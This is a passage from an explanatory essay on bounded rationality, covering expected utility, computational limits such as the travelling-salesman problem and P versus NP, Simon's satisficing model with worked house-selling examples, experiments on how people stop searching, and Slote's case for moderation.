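# Bounded rationality, satisficing and bounded optimality as revisions of the rational-agent ideal

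## The ideal of perfect maximization and its computational limits

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited information, time and computing power choose, and of how they ought to choose. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, introduced the term in the 1950s to name his case against the "economic man" of textbook theory. Economic man knows his options, foresees where each one leads and calculates which is best for him. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing him with an agent that has only the information and computing power of a real organism. Later writers have also replaced him with limited agents, but in quite different ways, and it is hard to see what each of them changes without first understanding the original.

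### Expected utility

Simon's paper lists the parts of the classical model. An agent has a set of actions open to it. Each action may lead to one of several outcomes, meaning future states of affairs. A pay-off function V gives every outcome s a number, its utility, which represents how much the agent values that outcome. And for every action a there is a probability P(s | a) that s will follow if the agent does a. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible pay-offs, each weighted by its probability:

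EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s), summed over all outcomes s

The classical rule, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, is to take the action with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the rule of maximizing expected utility with two gambles. The first offers an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. The second has the same outcomes, but a two-thirds chance of losing. For an agent whose utility is simply money, the first gamble is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5, and the second is worth ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0. This agent prefers the first gamble to both the second and not gambling. A different agent needs the €10 for the bus home, so it assigns a utility of −30 to losing, 20 to winning and 0 to not gambling. For this agent, the gambles are worth −5 and about −13, so it follows the same rule perfectly by declining both.

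John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that utilities need not be arbitrary numbers. They can be derived from the agent's preferences among gambles, provided those preferences meet certain conditions. The encyclopedia gives three. Ordering requires that the agent can compare any two gambles, and that if it ranks P at least as high as Q and Q at least as high as R, it ranks P at least as high as R. Continuity requires that when Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q, so that nothing is infinitely better than anything else. Independence requires that if the agent prefers P to Q, it also prefers a mixture of P and any third gamble to a mixture of Q and that gamble in the same proportions. If an agent's preferences satisfy all three conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first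 has the higher expected utility.

These axioms restrict how preferences fit together but not what they are for, so an agent that cares only about filling a warehouse with buttons can satisfy all of them. The agent may choose by calculation, habit or instinct, as long as its preferences fit the required pattern. Some theorists reject particular axioms, and the encyclopedia describes the requirement that any two options be comparable as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, but this dispute is mostly separate from the one about limited computation.

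### Neutrality about ends

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon called behaviour substantively rational when it suits given goals within given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Substantive rationality, he noted, "depends upon the actor in only a single respect - his goals". He illustrated this with the problem of choosing a diet. Someone wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories within bounds. Food prices and contents then determine the answer, and a standard algorithm finds it. If the person wants the tastiest diet instead, another menu becomes the rational one, and the theory provides no basis for judging whether cheapness or taste is the better goal. In the 1955 paper, Simon had already placed preferences among the "givens" of a decision, alongside the available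 options, so the agent starts from them and does not arrive at them by reasoning.

Neutrality about ends is a convenient name for this silence, but it covers three separate claims.

Neutral assessment is the claim that no final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake, is irrational in itself. An agent can still be criticised for choosing the wrong means to a goal or for having circular preferences. For example, a traveller who wants to reach Edinburgh can be criticised for boarding the train to Plymouth, but not for wanting to be in Edinburgh.

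Separate specification is the claim that one can state an agent's goals without mentioning how it computes. Simon's formal scheme does this by defining the function V over outcomes, without reference to the agent's memory, speed or methods of search.

Free combination is the claim that an agent could exist with any final goal at any level of competence. Simon does not claim this in his remark, and it does not follow from the axioms. The formalism allows any utility function, but every agent in it is perfectly competent, so it gives no information about which goals a slow or forgetful agent could have. Free combination is also distinct from neutral assessment, which concerns how to judge an agent that already exists.

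A person can accept some of these three claims and reject others, so an argument that undermines one may not affect the other two. Someone may hold that no final goal is irrational and still doubt that a thermostat could want to prove a theorem. Someone else may think it irrational to pursue suffering for its own sake but grant that a brilliant agent could do so.

### Why no agent can carry out the rule

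The classical model makes what Simon in 1955 called "severe demands" on the agent, which must attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and, under the expected-utility rule, know the probability of each. The model does not allow for unanticipated consequences. Simon found no evidence that people perform these computations, or could perform them, in any situation of real complexity. In simple cases, anyone can find the best option at a glance, as in his 1976 paper's example of a choice between a quarter and a dime.

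The difficulty arises even when the goal is precise and there is no uncertainty. In the travelling-salesman problem, a salesman who knows the distances between cities must find the shortest route that visits each city once and returns home. For n cities with a fixed starting point, the other n − 1 can follow in any order, which gives (n − 1)! sequences. Each trip has the same length as its reverse, so the number to compare is (n − 1)!/2. A computer that checked a billion trips per second would need the following times.

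| Cities | Different round trips | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 15 | about 44 billion | 44 seconds |
| 20 | about 6 × 10^16 | almost 2 years |
| 25 | about 3 × 10^23 | about 10 million years |
| 30 | about 4 × 10^30 | about 140 trillion years |

If a program checks every possible trip, a machine a thousand times faster would handle only a few more cities in the same time. Cleverer methods avoid checking every trip, and complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, covers how much work such methods can save.

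Complexity theorists call a problem intractable when the computation needed to solve it becomes impractical as the problem grows. Their usual test is whether the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight, while going from 10 to 20 cities multiplies the number of round trips that visit each city once by more than 300 billion.

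For many problems nobody knows a method that passes this test, even though checking a proposed answer is easy. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, which may take an hour to fill in and seconds to check. Lance Fortnow's example, in the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can verify such a group, but no known method of finding one is much faster than trying every group of 300. The class of problems with quickly checkable answers is called NP. Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

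The P versus NP question is whether such a fast method exists, and it remained open in early December 2026. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Fortnow agrees but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, while the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Basu and Sabin quote, feels that a proof "is not far".

"NP-hard" does not mean that the time required must grow exponentially, multiplying by a fixed factor with each added element. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that it must for one central NP-hard problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted this conjecture, and reported that the proof checker Lean had verified a version of the result. The result has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the new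 algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

A problem can be NP-hard without every instance being hard. Simon wrote in 1976 that computing the best tour was infeasible "for problems of any size and complexity", which now looks too strong. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that current tools can solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-hard problems, including the travelling salesman problem. But hard instances still exist, and Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) deliberately constructed some in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*. A standard method looks for the shortest set of links between cities and adds constraints that forbid the route from breaking up into separate loops. A modest number of these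 constraints is usually enough, but in the new instances the number needed grows exponentially with the number of cities. With any fewer, the shortest solution is a set of disconnected loops that is shorter than any real tour. The running time of Concorde, a leading program for the problem, also grows exponentially on these instances. An agent may therefore do very well on the problems it usually meets and still have no method that finds the best action in every case.

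Settling for a nearly best answer makes some problems easier, but not all. When no detour through a third city is ever shorter than the direct road, a fast method from 1976 guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, according to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). Nobody improved on that figure until 2020, and then only by a factor with 35 zeros after the decimal point. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a large family of optimization problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation technique.

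Chess was Simon's favourite illustration of these limits. The game involves no chance, and every position is objectively won, lost or drawn, so a best move always exists. But finding it by working through the whole game would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, according to an estimate by Simon that the encyclopedia reports. Simon put the number of legal continuations over just sixteen moves, eight by each side, at about 10^24, which a machine examining a billion per second would need some 30 million years to get through. Chess programs now beat every human player without searching the whole game tree.

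### Savage's digit of pi

Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave the theory of subjective probability its best-known form, raised a difficulty with the theory in a passage from the 1960s, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and the digits of π follow from its definition. The person therefore has to compute the digit, even if, as Savage put it, "this would really be wasteful".

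Suppose the prize for naming the digit is €10, and the computer time to work it out costs €50. A guess has one chance in ten of being right, so it wins €1 on average. Computing the digit wins the €10 but loses €40 overall, so any sensible person guesses. Yet the theory cannot justify the reasoning behind the guess, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. If the digit is 7, an ideal agent is certain that it is 7 and could not give it one chance in ten. Unlike the travelling salesman and the chess player, Savage's bettor could do what the ideal requires, but would be foolish to.

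Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort that thinking takes, and suspected, but could not show, that the attempt would end in paradox. The encyclopedia describes several replies. The statistician I. J. Good replaced the unknown digit with an accomplice who knows it and keeps quiet. One can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without doubting a logical truth, but the problem, according to the encyclopedia, is that this changes what the uncertainty is about. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept the ideal and devised a measure of how far a person's probabilities depart from it. Another proposal treats an event as possible until the agent has worked out that it conflicts with the agent's information. This comes closest to what the bettor needs, because all ten digits remain possible until someone does the calculation. But it also makes what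 it is rational to believe depend on which deductions the agent has made so far, as well as on the agent's goals and evidence.

### Description, standard and advice

How serious these difficulties are depends on what the rule of maximizing expected utility is used for. The encyclopedia distinguishes three uses. A descriptive theory explains or predicts how people choose, a normative theory supplies a standard for judging their choices, and a prescriptive theory gives advice, which must take account of what the recipient can do. In arithmetic, for example, the standard for correct sums is set by Peano's axioms, a few assumptions from which the properties of whole numbers follow. A good teacher would not use the axioms to help a child who adds badly, and would teach children and adults differently, though the right answers are the same for both. The axioms also do not describe how people think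 when they add, but they are still relevant to description, because saying that someone added wrongly assumes that they were trying to add.

Expected-utility maximization fails to describe how people choose even where the computation is easy. Simon reported experiments in which subjects earned a reward for each correct prediction of the next symbol in a random sequence, where one symbol came up 70% of the time and another 30%. Always naming the more common symbol gives 70% correct. The subjects looked for patterns and named each symbol about as often as it appeared, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% correct. Lack of computing power can hardly explain this choice of strategy. The rule also fails as advice wherever nobody can follow it, and Simon saw no point in prescribing a solution that no feasible procedure will find.

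The case against perfect maximization as a standard is weaker. A sum too long for anyone to work out still has a correct answer, and a travelling salesman problem still has a shortest tour even if no one can find it. In their early work Simon and Good both kept expected utility as the standard for rational choice while stressing the effort needed to apply it. Savage's bettor is a harder case for this defence. Unlike a child who gets a sum wrong, the bettor who declines to compute the digit seems to have made no mistake, and Savage himself called some departures from the theory "laudable". If that is right, the standard itself is at fault in at least some cases, and better advice will not fix it.

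Some part of the ideal then has to be revised, and it is not obvious which. One candidate is the demand for the best option, which Simon replaced with satisficing: searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it. Another is the assumption that thinking uses no time or other resources. A third is the practice of judging actions one at a time. Bounded optimality instead judges the program that produces them against the other programs the same machine could run. Simon had laid the basis for all three revisions in 1955, when he allowed that part of an agent's "environment" may lie inside its own skin, so that its limits count among the givens of its problem. What is rational for an agent then depends on its limits as well as its goals, which raises the question of whether the standard can account for those limits without altering the goals.

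## Satisficing: Simon's rule of stopping at good enough

Simon's satisficer looks for an option that is good enough, not the best one. Psychologists call the threshold for "good enough" an aspiration level. A satisficer who wants a flat with a rent below €900 and a commute of under half an hour takes the first one that meets both conditions, even with forty listings unread. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, traced the idea to Kurt Lewin and other psychologists, who had found that people's aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce.

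### The model of 1955

The 1955 model keeps the classical actions, outcomes and pay-offs but requires less of the agent at each step. Simon first distinguished the actions open to an agent from the ones it considers. A traveller may have forty ways of getting from Paris to Rome and think of only three. A classical agent would compare all forty, whereas Simon's traveller chooses among the three and looks for a fourth only if none of them will do. According to Giarlotta and Petralia's *Simon's bounded rationality* (2024), this distinction led to a line of economic research on "limited consideration".

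Simon then simplified the pay-off function V(s) to two values, 1 if the outcome s is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The aspiration level is the boundary between them. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Simon himself raised the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 both count as 1, though any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. He answered that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether $25,000 will ever come. Alternatively, the seller's real utility may rise steeply up to some price and then flatten out, and a two-valued function would then approximate it fairly well.

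Either way, the seller still wants more money rather than less, so the two-valued function simplifies his goal rather than describing it. In chess, by contrast, a win in sixty moves counts for as much as a win in twenty, so a scale of win, draw and loss is exactly what the players care about. The formula alone therefore does not show whether such a function describes what an agent wants or merely makes choosing easier.

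With these pieces Simon defined a new decision rule:

1. Find a set S′ of outcomes that are all satisfactory, so that V(s) = 1 for every s in S′.
2. Find an action a whose possible outcomes all lie in S′.

Suppose the traveller must be in Rome by six in the evening for a wedding, so any outcome in which she arrives by then is satisfactory. A flight that lands at half past four could easily be two hours late, so she rejects it. A night train due at ten in the morning would get her there in time even after a long delay, so she books it. She does not need to estimate the probability of each delay, rank an arrival at ten against one at noon, or look into the other thirty-eight routes. As long as she cares only whether she arrives by six, she knows that no further information could improve her choice.

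The second step is strict because few actions rule out every bad outcome. Even a night train, for example, can break down. Simon had listed looser versions in a 1953 draft for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The agent could accept any action whose expected pay-off reaches some level k, or any action that has at most a small probability ε of a pay-off below k. Both versions require the probabilities that the two-step rule avoids, and neither appears in the published paper.

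Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game chess positions. He looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position and then examined the opponent's replies. If any reply led to a position that was not clearly won, he dropped the move and tried another. He had to examine fewer than 100 of the roughly 10^24 ways the next sixteen moves could go. This was a rough estimate from favourable cases. The 1953 draft describes both positions as combinations, sequences of forcing moves that leave the opponent few sensible replies. Simon also noted that the saving depends on players being able to recognise a good share of the won positions as won; a player who could recognise a win only at checkmate would save very little.

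### Goals without a common scale

Many choices involve several goals at once. Simon's example was someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. Classical theory requires a complete ranking of outcomes, so this person must have some view of how much salary a better climate is worth. Simon instead gave each outcome a separate pay-off for each goal (V₁, V₂, … , Vₙ) and each pay-off its own aspiration level (k₁, k₂, … , kₙ). An outcome is satisfactory if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i.

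A job seeker might require at least €50,000 a year and at least 25 days of holiday. A job with €52,000 and 26 days would be acceptable, but one with €90,000 and 24 days would not, although many people would gladly give up two days of holiday for an extra €38,000. Setting a separate minimum for each goal spares the agent from deciding how much pay a day of holiday is worth, but it also prevents a large gain on one goal from making up for a small shortfall on another.

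Simon applied the same device to groups, with one pay-off for each member, and to uncertain actions, with one pay-off for each possible outcome. He had met the underlying problem in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the programme's aims but kept quarrelling over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal returns by spending until another dollar did as much good on one as on the other. Simon concluded in his Nobel lecture that they could not do this because nobody could measure those returns. One administrator saw a playground as a green space in a gray city, while the other saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance.

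This part of the model changes the assumptions about preferences as well as the method of search. The ordering axiom requires an agent to be able to compare any two gambles. Simon's job seeker can accept or reject every job without being able to say which of two acceptable jobs is better, and so may have no single utility function.

### When too many options pass, or none

The two-step rule does not guarantee exactly one answer. If several options are satisfactory, Simon has the agent take the first one it finds, so the choice depends on the order of search. He admitted that there was no theory to predict that order for cases like chess.

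If no option is satisfactory, the agent can lower its aspiration level or consider more options. When satisfactory options are easy to find, it raises the level or considers fewer options. Simon called this a "vague principle" and left open how to formalise it. He called an organism persistent if it responds to failure mainly by widening its search and only a little by lowering its standards. He had seen such persistence when he gave students and friends a problem that could end in large profits or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were very reluctant to choose among the options on offer and tried to invent safer ones.

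Simon wrote that if an agent could measure its pay-offs and search costs on one scale, there would be an optimal degree of persistence, and organisms that came closer to it could be called more rational. This has led some economists to regard satisficing as a form of maximizing. But in Simon's view real organisms generally know neither the costs of search nor the weights to put on their different goals, and this was his whole reason for studying the simpler rule. He also noted, without modelling it, that experience can change the pay-off function itself, since an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some.

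### From good options to good procedures

In his 1976 paper, Simon shifted attention from what an agent chooses to how it chooses. In his diet problem, a theorist of substantive rationality asks which diet is cheapest, while a theorist of procedural rationality asks how to find it and how much computing each method takes. Simon described the mathematics of computation as a normative theory of procedural rationality because it ranks procedures by how efficiently a given kind of machine can carry them out. For the travelling salesman problem, the recommended procedure is one that finds good routes efficiently, even if they are not the shortest.

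Simon acknowledged that satisficing combines two changes, from judging solutions to judging procedures and from seeking the best option to seeking a good one. The first change doesn't require the second. Someone who compares two algorithms for finding the cheapest diet is judging procedures, even though both algorithms look for the optimum.

Simon's own work for industry combined optimizing with satisficing. He and three colleagues wanted a rule for setting a factory's level of production. Changing the workforce with every change in orders is expensive, and so is holding large stocks, and each month's decision affects the following months. A general solution required far too much computing, so the team assumed that every cost was quadratic, growing with the square of the deviation from some ideal level. The best policy is then a simple linear formula that needs only the average forecast of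 sales, not the probability of every possible level. The formula was optimal for the simplified model, and the team hoped it would be good enough for the real factory.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that decision makers can satisfice either by finding the best solution to a simplified problem or by finding a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. This use of "satisfice" is broader than the rule of searching until an option meets a set standard.

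Simon also had some evidence that people choose roughly this way. Studies of chess experts, begun by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, found that they seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving, in line with Simon's 1955 estimate. They recognise familiar patterns of pieces, search selectively, and stop when a move is good enough given what they have come to expect from the position. Simon had less evidence from outside the laboratory. He cited one study of an investment trust officer and another of management graduates looking for jobs, and conceded that he could not supply many recent examples.

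### Selling a house in five days

An aspiration level can itself be chosen by maximizing. Simon showed this in an appendix to his 1955 paper, where a seller sets an acceptance price each day, takes the highest offer above it, and waits until the next day if there is none. The appendix contains only formulas, but an example with invented figures shows how they work.

Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for five days. Every price between $100,000 and $200,000 is equally likely, refused offers do not come back, and on the fifth day the seller must accept whatever is offered. Simon proved that the best acceptance price for any day equals the expected sale price if the seller waits. With any other acceptance price, the seller would sometimes accept less than waiting would bring on average, or refuse more.

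The seller can therefore calculate the acceptance prices backwards from the deadline. The fifth day's offer is worth $150,000 on average, so $150,000 is the acceptance price on day four. Half of all offers exceed it, and those average $175,000. A seller who reaches day four can expect ½ × 175,000 + ½ × 150,000 = $162,500, which becomes the acceptance price for day three. On that day 37.5% of offers are high enough, and they average $181,250, so the expected price is 0.375 × 181,250 + 0.625 × 162,500, or about $169,500. Repeating the calculation gives acceptance prices of about $174,200, $169,500, $162,500 and $150,000 for the first four days, and an expected sale price of about $177,500.

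To calculate these prices, the seller needs what Simon called "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of future offers. Once the prices are set, the seller only has to look at today's offer. Simon therefore described a more "bumbling" seller, who starts high, watches what people offer, and adjusts the price up or down without calculating any probabilities. The table compares the optimal prices with some simpler rules. The last column shows the results of the same rules if the seller has misjudged the market and offers actually range from $80,000 to $160,000.

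| Rule | Expected sale, offers of $100,000–$200,000 | Expected sale, offers of $80,000–$160,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal prices for the $100,000–$200,000 market | $177,500 | $124,400 |
| Fixed level of $160,000 | $176,100 | $120,000 |
| Fixed level of $195,000 | $158,800 | $120,000 |
| Start at $195,000 and cut the price by $15,000 a day | $174,800 | $124,400 |
| Refuse the first offer, then take the first that beats it | $165,000 | $132,000 |

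A seller who has judged the market correctly loses very little by using a sensible fixed level. A level of $160,000 yields about $1,400 less than the optimum, and the best fixed level, about $166,900, yields about $176,750. A badly chosen level loses much more. At $195,000 the seller turns down nineteen offers in twenty and has an 81% chance of still owning the house on the last day. But a seller who starts at $195,000 and lowers the level each day recovers most of that loss.

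If the seller has misjudged the market, the optimal prices for the first three days are higher than anyone will pay. Only the rule that bases its standard on the first offer still does fairly well. With correct information about the weaker market, the seller could have expected $142,000, so the value of the optimal method depends heavily on knowledge the seller may not have. Similarly, in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) found that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under risk, where people know the options and their probabilities, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where they do not.

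### Whether good enough is easier to compute

Once the house seller knows the odds, the calculation takes a few minutes. The travelling salesman, by contrast, knows every distance but still cannot work out the shortest route. Simon expected a lower standard to help here as well. In 1955 he compared satisficing to testing whether a plan is feasible. A wartime production plan is feasible if it uses no more workers and steel than a country has, and optimal if no feasible plan produces more. Someone who only needs output above a certain amount can add that requirement to the limits on workers and steel. They can then accept any plan that meets them all, without checking whether a better one exists.

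But finding a plan that meets a set standard is not always easier than finding the best one. For example, deciding whether there is a round trip shorter than k kilometres is NP-complete. If a machine could answer this question quickly for every k, it could also be used to find the length of the shortest trip. When distances are whole numbers and the shortest trip is under a million kilometres, one could ask whether there is a trip shorter than 500,000 kilometres, then try 250,000 or 750,000 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Twenty questions would give the exact length, so a fast method for satisficing at any level would also be a fast method for finding the optimum.

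In other hard problems, any answer that meets the requirements is as good as any other. One is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Another example from Computational Complexity is colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. Both are pure satisficing problems, and a fast general method for either would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

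Some problems also become much easier when any solution will do, not just the best one. In the blocks world, a standard test problem for planning programs, a robot must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given set of new stacks, moving one block at a time. It is easy to find a plan that works, because the robot can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. This never takes more than two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan is harder, because the robot must work out which blocks can go straight to their final places. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. Malte Helmert showed in 2003 that in several other standard planning problems, including the delivery of parcels by trucks with unlimited fuel, it is also easy to find some plan but NP-hard to find the shortest. If fuel is limited, even finding some plan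 can be NP-hard.

### How far the standard has to fall

Computer scientists often define "good enough" as a share of the best possible result. An algorithm that guarantees 90% of the optimum on every input is in effect a satisficer that always reaches its level. For many problems there is a sharp boundary between shares that a fast algorithm can guarantee and shares that are NP-hard to guarantee. If true, the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, would let researchers locate these boundaries for a very large family of problems.

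A unique game is a network in which every point must get one colour from a fixed list. Each link has a rule that pairs up the colours, so each colour at one end permits only one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the links to work out the rest. The unique games conjecture concerns networks in which even the best colouring breaks a few rules. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) gives the exact statement from the AI proof that OpenAI released in October 2026: for any ε and δ between 0 and ½, there is a list of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from networks where no colouring obeys more than a fraction δ.

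If ε and δ are both 1%, for example, then unless P equals NP, no fast method is guaranteed to obey even 2% of the rules in every network where 99% can be obeyed. Lowering the standard from nearly perfect to very poor therefore does not make this problem easy. According to Aaronson, many experts had doubted the conjecture. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove it.

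Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT*, explain that the wider consequences come from a theorem by Prasad Raghavendra. The theorem covers problems of satisfying as many constraints as possible. A standard method replaces each yes-or-no variable with an arrow in a space of many dimensions, solves the resulting easier problem, and then converts the arrows back into yes-or-no values. Raghavendra showed that if the conjecture is true and P differs from NP, some version of this method comes arbitrarily close to the best share that any fast algorithm can guarantee. His general algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

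One such problem is Max-Cut, in which the goal is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. The arrow method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a separate proof, which does not use the conjecture, that guaranteeing any fixed higher share is NP-hard. A satisficer who needs 87% of the best cut therefore has a fast method that always works, but no fast method can guarantee 88% unless P equals NP.

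Sometimes the boundary is what coin tossing can achieve. Suppose each clause in a long list offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". If every variable is set by a coin toss, all three alternatives fail one time in eight, so 7/8 of the clauses are satisfied on average. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to guarantee any larger share, even for lists where every clause can hold at once. For lists that mix clauses of different lengths, Brakensiek and colleagues found, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, that no fast algorithm can guarantee even 87.34%, which is slightly less than 7/8. The best fast algorithm with a full proof guarantees 79.68%. Given a proof of the conjecture, their result depends only on P being different from NP.

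These results all concern meeting a standard, fixed in advance, on every input. Simon's satisficer can lower the standard instead. A salesman can search for an hour for a route under 1,000 kilometres, raise the limit to 1,050 if he finds none, and keep raising it until he finds one. This process always ends with a route, often a very good one, because many practical instances are much easier than the worst case. But he has no guarantee of how good the route will be, since the limit at which he stops depends on how his search went, and the best route could still be much shorter.

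The aspiration level also depends on his equipment, because with a faster computer he might have found a route under 1,000 kilometres within the hour. If the level were one of his final goals, buying a faster computer would change what he ultimately wants. It seems more natural to say he wanted a short route all along and the level was part of his method for finding one. This fits Simon's remark in his Nobel lecture that choice with adjustable aspirations might even be equivalent to optimal choice in the long run, once search costs are included.

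### Experiments on how people stop searching

Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, points out that it is hard to tell from people's choices alone whether they satisfice. A shopper who buys the third-best toaster may have stopped looking early, or may simply like that toaster more. To separate the two explanations, Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, proposed recording the provisional choices people make while they are still thinking. They worked out which patterns in such a record are consistent with examining options one by one, and which with stopping once an option reaches a fixed level of value, called a reservation level.

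Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, put this into practice with options that were amounts of money, each written as a string of additions and subtractions. Everyone therefore wanted the largest amount but had to do arithmetic to find it. Subjects saw 10, 20 or 40 options, each with either three or seven operations. They could change their selection at any time, and the experimenters paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment. It was therefore in their interest to always have the best option found so far selected.

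Subjects regularly failed to choose the best option. They mostly switched from lower to higher amounts, as people do when they examine options in sequence. Most stopped once they reached a reservation level, an amount they considered good enough.

| Operations in each option | 10 options | 20 options | 40 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | $9.54 | $11.18 | $15.54 |
| Seven | $6.36 | $9.95 | $10.84 |

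These results support the satisficing model as a description of how people stop, but they do not show that people stop too early. When each further option takes the same effort to examine and the searcher can return to earlier ones, the optimal policy is also to stop at a fixed level. Harder sums increase the effort per option, so an optimal searcher would lower that level, as the subjects did. The number of options, however, should not affect the level, because an optimal searcher weighs the effort of examining one more option against the likely gain, and neither changes when more options are waiting. With simple sums, the subjects' level rose by $6 as the number of options went from 10 to 40. This is closer to Simon's idea that aspirations rise in richer surroundings, although he had in mind a response to experience, and the subjects could see from the start how many options they had.

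Satisficing can also be tested outside the laboratory, using records of the web pages that shoppers visit. According to Dean, satisficers should buy the last item they looked at, unless they have looked at everything, and the better their best find so far, the less likely they should be to keep searching. A shopper who returns to an earlier page to buy, with other shops still unvisited, does not fit the model.

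Results from an eye-tracking study were more mixed. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked where people looked while they chose among different numbers of items with little time. The subjects were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, and their rule for stopping combined features of satisficing and optimal search. Their first looks were unrelated to the value of the items, but they looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices towards the items there. Their choices therefore depended partly on the order of search, for which Simon had no theory.

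## Whether settling for less than the best can be rational in itself

Simon's satisficer stops searching before he has found the best option, but he does not turn down a better option he already knows about. Simon wrote in 1959 that a firm with several options above its aspiration level takes the best of those it knows. The philosopher Michael Slote argued in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985) that a rational person may decline something better simply because what they have is enough. Most philosophers who accept satisficing accept it only as a means of doing better overall. In *Two Views of Satisficing* (2004), Slote called the belief that satisficing can be rational in itself "decidedly the minority view".

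### Declining something better

In Slote's simplest example, a woman is at her office desk in mid-afternoon, neither hungry nor full. The refrigerator beside her holds free snacks, and she knows she would enjoy one. She is not on a diet, not too busy to eat and not worried about spoiling her dinner, but she doesn't take a snack because she is fine as she is. Slote thinks that most people often do this and that it is not irrational.

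A snack is such a small pleasure that she may not regard missing it as a loss, so Slote added a case with higher stakes. The hero of a fairy tale gets one wish and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He admits that he would be better off with more, but sticks to his request when the fairy asks whether he is sure. Slote observed that fairy tales, though full of lessons about human folly, do not usually treat this hero as a fool.

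A sceptic could suspect that the hero has a hidden motive. He may fear that great wealth would corrupt him, in which case the smaller sum really is best for him. Slote agreed that some people choose less for such reasons but saw no reason to assume that everyone does. He compared the sceptic to someone who insists that all human action is selfish. A man who dies to save others may be acting on his strongest preference, but that does not mean dying was good for him. What people want can differ from what would benefit them, and a moderate person does not want every available benefit.

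This distinction affects what Slote's examples can refute. The expected-utility rule takes preferences as given, so a hero who prefers comfort to riches obeys it by asking for comfort. Slote was attacking a stronger view, which he found in Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, that rational people seek what is best for themselves when only their own interests are at stake. That view requires people to want as much of their own good as they can get, so it is not neutral about ends.

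Slote described two reasons a moderate person might give for taking less: not needing more, and being satisfied with things as they are. As an example of the first, many people who could have two free copies of the morning paper take only one, even if a second would be no trouble. As an example of the second, a hotel guest may refuse a nervous new employee's offer to swap the guest's newspaper for an identical copy. Nobody's well-being is at stake in either case, so the examples show only that these reasons can break ties. Slote thought it implausible that a reason strong enough to break ties could never outweigh a gain in well-being. But a genuine reason can still be too weak to outweigh a large gain, and the fairy-tale hero gives up a very large one.

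### Satisficing for the sake of something larger

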